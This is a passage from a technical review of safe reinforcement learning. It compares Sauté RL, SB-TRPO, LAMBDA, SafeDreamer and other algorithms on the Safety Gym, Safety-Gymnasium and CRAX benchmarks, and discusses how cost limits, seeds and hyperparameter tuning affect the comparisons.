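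For their Safety Gym test, Sootla and colleagues used an easier task than the standard ones. It has one unsafe region in a fixed place near the goal, and the episode ends when the robot gets there. They avoided random layouts because some might have no safe solution. The budget was 20. These are the results for the Point robot, with costs taken from training episodes:

| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
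|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 2.89 | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
| CPO | 2.93 | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.90 | 18.2 | 52 | 60 |
| CVaR Lagrangian | 2.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

TRPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on average, but at least one episode in ten had a cost of 52 or more. Sauté TRPO almost eliminated such episodes and lost little return. CVaR Lagrangian, which limits the average cost of only the worst episodes, did nearly as well but still had some high-cost episodes.

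The comparison favors Sauté RL, though. Sootla and colleagues set the budget at roughly the average cost of plain TRPO, so the methods that limit average cost had nothing to correct. They also tuned Sauté TRPO for this task but used default settings for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. Even so, when they tested the saved policies separately, a few Sauté episodes went over budget.

### SB-TRPO: a limit of zero

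A budget of 25 unsafe steps makes little sense if a single collision is a catastrophe, so *SB-TRPO* sets the limit at zero. Because cost is never negative, a policy that meets this limit on average also meets it in practically every episode.

Older algorithms work poorly with this limit. CPO can rarely satisfy it, so much of its training consists of recovery steps that ignore reward. In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier can rise but never fall, because cost can't drop below the limit.

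SB-TRPO asks each update for only part of the cost reduction that is possible:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le J_C(\pi_k) - \beta\big(J_C(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big), \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi) \le \delta$$

Here $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region can reach, and $\beta$ is the fraction of the possible reduction that the update must achieve. If the current cost is 40 and the lowest reachable cost is 36, an update with $\beta = 0.75$ has to bring cost down to 37 and can use the remaining freedom to raise reward. Setting $\beta = 1$ recovers CPO. In practice, the algorithm computes one step that is best for reward and one that is best for cost, then mixes in just enough of the cost step to reach the required reduction.

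If the number of states is finite and $\beta$ is below 1, exact updates converge to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost. A robot with continuous sensor readings falls outside this theorem, so the evidence that matters here is experimental. The experiments used level-2 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with 20 million steps and five seeds. On PointGoal2 the results were:

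| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Episodes with no unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

CPO had the most safe episodes in this table, but its negative return means it failed at the task. SB-TRPO made some progress on the task and completed about two thirds of its episodes without an unsafe step. Its average cost of 18 is within the usual limit of 25, even though the episodes with unsafe steps had an average cost of about 56. With the Car robot on the Circle task, 99% of its episodes had no unsafe steps.

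Neither algorithm makes training itself safe. Sootla and colleagues list violations during training as an unsolved problem for Sauté RL, and SB-TRPO assumes training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting.

### Learning from imagined experience

A model-based agent uses its real steps to train a network that predicts the next state, and often the reward and cost, from the current state and action. The agent can then start from a stored situation, try out actions inside the model, and learn from the predicted results. Crashes inside the model do no harm, but the agent usually still needs some real contact with hazards to learn which situations incur a cost.

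Errors in the model can make an unsafe policy look safe. If the model places a hazard slightly to the left of its true position, the agent may learn a route that avoids the predicted hazard but crosses the real one. Training makes this worse because it searches for policies with high predicted return and low predicted cost, and some of those look good only because the model is wrong about them. Errors also build up over an imagined episode, since each prediction is the starting point for the next.

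Keeping the imagined episodes short limits the build-up of model errors, but makes cost estimates less accurate because short episodes miss later costs. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) described this conflict in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*. On simulated walking robots, their algorithm matched model-free methods with 10 to 20 times fewer real samples and satisfied constraints about as well.

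### Model-based PPO-Lagrangian

*Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (Jayant and Bhatnagar, 2022) trains PPO-Lagrangian mostly on data generated by a learned model of the environment. The model is an ensemble of networks that start from different random weights. Each network predicts a range of possible next states, and the algorithm picks one network at random for every simulated step. Training continues inside the model as long as the policy keeps improving under a large enough share of the networks. When that share falls too low, the agent collects new real data and retrains the ensemble.

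The imagined episodes are shorter than real ones, so their total cost is too low to compare with the full limit. Shrinking the limit in proportion turns a limit of 18 into 1.8 if an imagined episode is a tenth as long as a real one. Jayant and Bhatnagar found that agents still broke the real limit after this correction, because the model's predictions were also wrong. They replaced $d$ with $\beta d$ in the multiplier's update and chose $\beta$ by hand. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in SB-TRPO.) A smaller $\beta$ gave safer agents, but a very small one also reduced return.

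The method was tested on PointGoal and CarGoal with 15 hazards, a cost limit of 18 and eight seeds. The observations were also changed to make the environment model easier to learn. After 450,000 real steps, the agents stayed within the cost limit and got about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian did after about 2 million steps.

Jayant and Bhatnagar report that their agent had about 60% fewer violations over the whole of training than PPO-Lagrangian. But it also took less than a quarter as many steps, so it must have had more violations per step. The total was lower because training was shorter. Avoiding hazards can also slow the model's learning, because the agent collects less varied data, an effect they saw most clearly on DoggoGoal1.

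### LAMBDA

LAMBDA, which As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, makes direct use of the model's uncertainty. It keeps a probability distribution over the model's weights and draws five versions of the model from it. For each stored situation, it imagines the next 15 steps under all five. It then uses the highest predicted return and the highest predicted cost:

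$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{p \in \mathcal P} J_R(\pi, p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p \in \mathcal P} J_C(\pi, p) \le d$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of models that are plausible given the data. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and five models predict costs of 10, 14, 18, 22 and 30 for the same policy. The average, 18.8, is within the limit, but LAMBDA uses the highest prediction, 30, and treats the policy as unsafe. The agent explores more because LAMBDA is optimistic about reward, but it is cautious where the models disagree because LAMBDA is pessimistic about cost. When As and colleagues used the average prediction instead, the agents were less safe, earned less reward and failed to learn PointButton1.

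LAMBDA also trains value networks to estimate the return and cost beyond the 15 steps it simulates. It simulates about 12 million steps for each real episode of 1,000 steps. Training for a million real steps took about 18 hours on one graphics card.

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on the SG6 tasks with the usual limit of 25 and five seeds. They replaced the lidar with a camera image of 64 by 64 pixels from the robot's point of view. The model-free baselines kept the 2019 set-up, which gave them 5 to 50 times as many real steps as LAMBDA. The last three columns give return as a multiple of what plain PPO earned:

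| Task | LAMBDA's real steps | LAMBDA's return | LAMBDA's cost | LAMBDA / PPO | TRPO-Lagrangian / PPO | CPO / PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 18.8 | 11.2 | 1.08 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| PointGoal2 | 1 million | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 16.7 | 23.1 | 1.28 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| PointPush1 | 2 million | 0.3 | 21.4 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| PointButton1 | 2 million | 5.4 | 21.7 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
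| DoggoGoal1 | 2 million | 5.9 | 11.4 | 5.40 | −1.26 | −0.72 |

LAMBDA was the only algorithm to stay within the cost limit on all six tasks, while CPO exceeded it on every one. LAMBDA's average relative return was 1.53, but most of that comes from DoggoGoal1, where PPO earned very little. Excluding that task, the average is 0.75, against 0.38 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.98 for CPO. The Doggo result is impressive, though, because no constrained algorithm had taught the robot to walk safely in 2019.

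LAMBDA failed on PointPush1 because the box blocks the camera's view of the goal while being pushed. Safety Gym's simulated lidar can see through objects, so the baselines didn't have this problem. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely.

LAMBDA was less safe during training than its final results suggest. Its cost rate was above 0.025, the level that matches the limit, on five of the six tasks. Relative to PPO's, its cost rate was also slightly higher on average than TRPO-Lagrangian's, at 0.47 against 0.40. The benefit was again fewer unsafe steps in total, because training was shorter. On PointGoal1, LAMBDA's cost rate of 0.034 gives about 34,000 unsafe steps over 1 million steps of training, compared with roughly 285,000 for TRPO-Lagrangian if its published rate covers all 10 million steps.

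### SafeDreamer

In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) aimed for almost no cost. They built three versions of their method on DreamerV3, a general model-based algorithm that learns from images.

The simplest method plans before every action. It generates 500 possible sequences of 15 actions and keeps those whose predicted cost is low enough. From these it selects the ones with the highest predicted return. If too few sequences meet the cost limit, it selects those with the lowest predicted cost instead. It then generates new sequences similar to the selected ones and repeats this for six rounds. The robot carries out only the first action, then plans again.

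The planner treats a sequence as safe if its predicted cost, scaled up to a whole episode, is within a limit. Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 per 1,000-step episode, or 0.03 per 15-step sequence, so one predicted unsafe step rules a sequence out. They didn't use a limit of zero for camera tasks because the model predicts a tiny cost even in safe places, so no sequence would have passed.

Fifteen steps may be too few to foresee a hazard, so a second version subtracts a penalty for estimated long-term cost, with a multiplier set by the PID rule. The third version runs faster because it does no planning while the robot acts. Instead, it trains a policy on imagined episodes with a Lagrange multiplier, much as LAMBDA does.

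Huang and colleagues trained on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks (PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1 and CarGoal1) for 2 million steps, with five runs each. The robot had front and rear cameras. The third version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. For this comparison, Huang and colleagues lowered LAMBDA's cost limit to 2, which is stricter than the 25 used in its own paper.

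No version was best on every task. Planning worked better on PointButton1, where gremlins move around. The trained policy worked better on PointPush1, where the robot learned to wedge its head into a gap in the box and push it quickly, a trick the planners had difficulty finding.

Huang and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with model-free methods on non-camera versions of PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, with altered observations and the cost limit of 2 for the baselines. SafeDreamer beat the model-free agents on both cost and return; they could reduce cost but struggled to earn much return. These agents trained for far fewer steps than the 10 million of the 2019 tests, which puts slow-learning methods at a disadvantage.

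Most of these results appear only as plots, but the paper gives exact scores for FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task on a racetrack with barriers. DreamerV3, which ignores cost, had a return of 32.2 and a cost of 56.4, while SafeDreamer had a return of 25.3 and a cost of 0.43. At most 1.7% of SafeDreamer's episodes can have a cost of 25 or more, because a larger share would raise the average above 0.43.

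SafeDreamer's safety depends on how well its model represents the scene. DreamerV3 trains its model partly to reconstruct the camera image. When Huang and colleagues removed this part of the training on PointGoal1, return rose more slowly and cost didn't fall.

### Safety during training

The LAMBDA paper left open how to satisfy the constraint during learning as well as at the end. Some of the same researchers later tried to solve this problem in *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024). They again combined optimism with pessimism about safety, but this time they proved that the agent stays safe while it learns and reaches a near-optimal policy in finite time. The proof relies on regularity assumptions about the constraints and the environment, and on a model whose uncertainty estimates are correct. A practical version extends the method to control from camera images. On standard benchmarks,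 it did well at tasks where exploration is difficult and stayed safe during training.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a cautious policy in reserve. The agent explores freely until it must hand control to that policy to stay safe, and it uses the model's uncertainty to judge when that is. Early in training, the model is uncertain about almost everything, so safe actions can look dangerous and the agent may hand over control unnecessarily. The method also requires someone to supply a safe policy before learning begins, and the agents in the 2019 benchmark had no such policy.

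## How did Safety Gym become a standard test, and can results from different papers be compared?

OpenAI released the code for Safety Gym's 18 tasks together with its own implementations of CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, so researchers could compare new algorithms with these three. OpenAI later archived the code and stopped updating it. Safety Gym also became harder to install because it depended on mujoco-py, a package that connects the MuJoCo simulator to Python and has had no updates since 2021.

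Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite on current software in *Safety-Gymnasium*. Their version connects to MuJoCo directly, installs with one command and renders camera images about twice as fast as the original. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) describe Safety-Gymnasium as the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous control.

In the rebuilt suite, Ji and colleagues kept the Point, Car and Doggo robots but adjusted the physics of Point and Car, which used to shake too much as they moved. They added two robots, Racecar and the four-legged Ant. They also kept the Goal, Button and Push tasks. The new tasks include Circle, in which the robot has to run around a circle without crossing a boundary, and Velocity, in which it has to run without breaking a speed limit. The suite also has camera tasks with more realistic scenes, tasks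 for several agents, and a pair of robotic hands that throw and catch a ball while keeping their finger joints within set angles.

The suite came with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. Ji and others also wrote the OmniSafe library, and other groups' papers now use its versions of CPO, FOCOPS and CUP as baselines. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended the original Safety Gym with drones and robot arms, seven kinds of task and eight kinds of constraint. Its seven safe algorithms all build on TRPO and use the same small network, so that differences in score would come from how each algorithm handles cost.

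### How the settings differ

Papers that use the same suite often train and score their agents differently. Two examples come from groups that did not build the software. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023), Hoang, Mai and Varakantham train an agent to copy its good episodes and avoid its bad ones. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025), Gao, Ding and colleagues give the agent a memory of unsafe states because they found that CPO and PID Lagrangian consistently underestimate future cost.

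| Paper | Tasks | Cost limit | Training steps | Seeds | Measure of safety during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues (2019) | Goal, Button, Push | 25 | 10 million (Doggo 100 million) | 3 | Cost rate |
| Stooke and colleagues | PointGoal1, CarButton1, DoggoGoal2, DoggoButton1 | 50 to 200 on Doggo | About 40 million on DoggoButton1 | 4 | Sum of violations |
| Yang and colleagues (CUP) | Goal and Button, with Point and Car | 25 | 2.5 million (500 iterations of 5,000) | 3 in the main plots, 10 in the appendix | Learning curves |
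| Hoang and colleagues | Goal, Button, Push | 18 | Starts from a trained policy | 6 | Learning curves |
| Gao and colleagues | Goal and Circle | 25 | 10 million | 6 | Learning curves |

Each of these choices can change the result. CUP's runs were a quarter as long as the 2019 runs for Point and Car, which favours algorithms that learn quickly. Stooke and colleagues used a recurrent network, which can retain information about hazards the robot has just passed. Hoang and colleagues started from a PPO-Lagrangian policy and got their best results when that policy had already trained for 30 million steps.

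Results also depend on the cost limit, and a simple correction can't remove that effect. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with different limits, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

Gao and colleagues and Hoang and colleagues both use the name "Safety Gym" for Safety-Gymnasium, whose Point and Car robots move differently from the originals. The full task names are a better guide to which version a paper used, since PointGoal1 is Safexp-PointGoal1-v0 in the 2019 version and SafetyPointGoal1-v0 in the newer one. Half of Gao and colleagues' navigation tests used Circle, which was not among the 18 benchmark environments in 2019.

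Gao and colleagues also describe their plotted costs as discounted. If they mean this literally, their limit of 25 is far looser than the 2019 limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that spends a quarter of its time in hazards has a discounted cost of about 25 but an undiscounted cost of 250 over 1,000 steps.

Hoang and colleagues remarked in a footnote that earlier papers had typically shown results only on PointGoal, the easiest task. They gave no count, and there were exceptions. The PID Lagrangian and CUP papers each used four tasks, and the LAMBDA paper used six. Testing only on PointGoal doesn't show whether a method can handle moving obstacles or a robot that is hard to control.

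None of the later papers in the table includes cost rate, the 2019 measure of safety during learning, in its main results. *Safety-Gymnasium* and *CRAX* also leave it out of theirs, but the LAMBDA paper reports it. Other measures have partly replaced it, but readers can't convert one into another from the published figures because some measures count only the cost above the limit.

### The same algorithm in different code

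Two papers can also report different scores for the same algorithm because they used different code. Ji and colleagues ran several implementations of four algorithms on ten tasks, with a cost limit of 25. On PointGoal1, CPO's return was 81% of plain PPO's in OpenAI's code, 78% in SafePO and 28% in a third library. CPO's cost was about twice the limit in OpenAI's code and the third library, but 10% over the limit in SafePO.

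On the same task, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 77% of the limit in OpenAI's code and 150% in SafePO. On CarButton1, the original FOCOPS code produced an agent with about half of PPO's return and six times the permitted cost. The SafePO version was only 21% over the limit but earned almost no return. A reader who saw only one of these results could misjudge the algorithm.

### Comparisons under one protocol

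Running every algorithm with the same code base, tasks and cost limit removes many of these problems. Ji and colleagues tested eight safe RL algorithms this way on 20 navigation tasks and six speed-limit tasks. On the speed-limit tasks, most algorithms stayed within the cost limit and earned similar returns, although TRPO-Lagrangian's cost on the Humanoid task was more than twice the limit. No algorithm was reliably safe on the navigation tasks.

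OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares the costs of all training episodes, not only those of the final policy, on four tasks across 10 million steps and five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian oscillated heavily and had the most extreme violations. PID Lagrangian's violations were markedly less extreme, CUP kept most of its costs below the limit, and Sauté RL also had less extreme violations and safer episodes overall. The results appear only as plots that leave out data more than three standard deviations from the average, which is a drawback in a study of extremes because it removes some of the worst episodes.

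The largest comparison is CRAX, a benchmark Tomilin and colleagues released in June 2026. It runs thousands of simulations at once on a graphics card and reaches about a million steps per second on its Point Goal task. Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second on the same machine, depending on the task. The full CRAX experiments took two weeks on one card, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that equivalent experiments on Safety-Gymnasium would have taken almost a year.

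CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Goal, Circle, Push and Velocity derive from Safety-Gymnasium. The other four are new:

- **Reach:** a robot arm reaches for a target without passing over hazards.
- **Height:** a humanoid moves forward while staying low, as if under a low ceiling.
- **Pathway:** a two-legged robot steps between hazards.
- **Lift:** a six-legged robot walks while keeping some of its feet off the ground.

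Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made some of the inherited tasks harder, and in several tasks the cost grows with the size of the violation instead of being 0 or 1. They therefore warn against comparing CRAX scores with published Safety-Gymnasium scores. On a speed-limit task they could match closely, PPO-Lagrangian behaved similarly in both suites, with a return near 3,000 and a cost hovering around 25.

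They trained each algorithm for 500 million steps with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25. An algorithm wins a task if it has the highest return among those with a cost below 25. The table shows how many tasks each algorithm won in their tests, alongside the same count for the 20 navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, calculated from the scores that Ji and colleagues published. On one of those 20 tasks, no algorithm stayed within the limit.

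| Algorithm | Safety-Gymnasium: wins (of 20) | Tasks kept safe | CRAX: wins (of 24) | Tasks kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | – | – | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 0 | 35% | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | – | – | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 70% | 2 | 96% |
| PID Lagrangian | 2 | 45% | 1 | 79% |
| Sauté RL (with PPO) | – | – | 1 | 25% |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | – | – | 1 | 50% |
| Plain PPO | 0 | 0% | 2 | 12% |
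| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 40% | – | – |
| RCPO (another Lagrangian method) | 4 | 35% | – | – |
| CPO | 3 | 40% | – | – |
| CUP | 2 | 55% | – | – |
| PCPO | 0 | 45% | – | – |

P3O adds a penalty to the objective and raises the penalty's weight while the agent is over the cost limit. CRPO takes a step to improve reward when cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it is not, without using a penalty.

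PPO-Lagrangian, the simplest method in the field, kept the most tasks safe in both comparisons. FOCOPS came second in CRAX but won none of the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. The two studies used different tasks, code and settings, any of which could explain why FOCOPS's results differed.

The counts also don't show how far an agent exceeded the cost limit. PID Lagrangian failed five CRAX tasks with costs between 25.2 and 26.5, while Sauté RL's costs on the tasks it failed ranged from 35 to 480. On the easiest Point Goal level, FOCOPS had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian (37.2 vs. 34.3), but PPO-Lagrangian won because its cost of 24.9 was within the limit and FOCOPS's cost of 25.1 was not.

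Some agents stayed safe at least partly by accident. Plain PPO won two tasks because it happened to stay within the cost limit, although it ignores cost. FOCOPS stayed safe on Lift partly because it barely learned to walk. At the easiest level, its return was 0.4, compared with 16.6 for P3O.

For safety during training, Tomilin and colleagues measured the average excess over the limit, as a fraction of the limit:

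$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat C(t) - d,\ 0\big)\,dt$$

Here $\hat C(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. With $d = 25$, a value of 0.5 means the cost exceeded the limit by 12.5 on average, counting times within the limit as zero.

They compared four algorithms on this measure at the easiest level. PID Lagrangian had smaller violations than PPO-Lagrangian wherever either broke the limit, which agrees with OmniSafe. P3O, the algorithm with the most wins, generally had the largest violations. On the Humanoid speed task, its average excess was larger than the limit itself, although its final policy was safe. P3O would be a poor choice among the four for a robot that has to learn in the real world.

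### Seeds and tuning

CRAX is fast enough for researchers to measure how much results depend on the random seed. Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on the eight easiest tasks and calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval would have been with fewer seeds. On average, it would have been the mean plus or minus about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

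Suppose an old algorithm has an average return of 20 over three seeds and a new one has 22. With intervals of 40%, the results are 20 ± 8 and 22 ± 9, so the 10% gain could easily be due to chance. With five seeds, the ranges still overlap, at about 20 ± 4 and 22 ± 5. Many published gains are of this size. For example, CSPO's return on PointGoal was 9% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's over five seeds. That gain may be real, because results on CRAX's version of the task vary unusually little between runs, with an interval of about 5% at ten seeds. On Push, Lift and Pathway, the interval at ten seeds was still about 30%.

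A narrow interval doesn't guarantee a reliable result either. On Reach and Push, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Sauté RL's only win in CRAX was on the easiest level of Reach, with a return of 176.6 over ten seeds. In a separate tuning experiment with the same settings and number of steps, its return over three seeds was 24.8. P3O's return was 98.6 over ten seeds and 31.4 over three. Seeds may not explain all of the difference, but anyone who had run only the smaller experiment would have ranked P3O above Sauté RL on return.

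Settings that have nothing to do with safety can matter just as much. PPO has a clip setting, which limits how far an update can usefully change the probability of an action. Tomilin and colleagues used 0.3 in their main comparison, a default that its designers had tuned for walking robots without constraints. They then tried 0.1, with three seeds and 300 million steps. The table shows returns at the easiest level:

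| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.3 → 0.1 | PID Lagrangian, 0.3 → 0.1 | P3O, 0.3 → 0.1 | FOCOPS (no clip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 33.9 → 37.2 | 34.0 → 37.3 | 34.3 → 37.4 | 36.8 |
| Point Push | 25.3 → 81.2 | 31.4 → 81.4 | 34.0 → 82.1 | 50.3 |
| Reach | 38.0 → 108.7 | 48.8 → 94.6 | 28.9 → 116.4 | 112.9 |

With the lower clip, all three PPO-based methods overtook FOCOPS on Point Push and roughly matched it on the other two tasks, with costs still close to the limit or below it. FOCOPS had previously looked like the best method for navigation. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only three seeds, because all three methods improved on all three tasks and an intermediate clip of 0.2 also helped. FOCOPS improves with tuning too, and its best return on Point Push was 71.2, after a longer run with a different setting.

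This makes small published gains hard to interpret. A researcher who tunes a new algorithm carefully but runs the baselines with default settings can get much higher returns without finding a better way to handle cost. The safety results were steadier, with cost on the two Point tasks staying within about 1.5 of the limit in nearly every configuration for PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian and FOCOPS.

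### The disagreement over Sauté RL

OmniSafe found Sauté RL safer than PPO-Lagrangian, but CRAX found it usually almost as unsafe as plain PPO. On CRAX's easiest Point Goal level, Sauté RL had a cost of 94, compared with 100 for PPO and 25 for PPO-Lagrangian. The difference between final and training costs can't explain the disagreement, because Sauté RL's final policies in CRAX were unsafe.

The settings probably explain much of it. Sootla and colleagues used no budget discount, but Tomilin and colleagues used one of 0.99, so the budget could recover during an episode. When they lowered the discount to 0.95, costs on three tasks were between 84 and 102. When they raised it to 0.999, the agent was safe on all three, but its return on the two Point tasks fell below zero. They also used a penalty of only 1 for going over budget. Larger penalties made the agent safer on Point Push but lowered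 its return.

On speed-limit tasks, Gao and colleagues found that Sauté RL kept to the limit well but earned less return than their own method. Together, the results suggest that Sauté RL can keep agents safe but needs careful tuning for each task. On Point Goal, CRAX found no setting that gave both safety and a good return.

CRAX included no model-based methods, so we can't tell from it how LAMBDA or SafeDreamer would rank against these algorithms. Both learn from camera images, which the model-free agents in CRAX handled badly. Tomilin and colleagues trained four algorithms on images, and on five of the eight tasks none of them learned a useful policy, not even plain PPO, which had no cost limit to meet.
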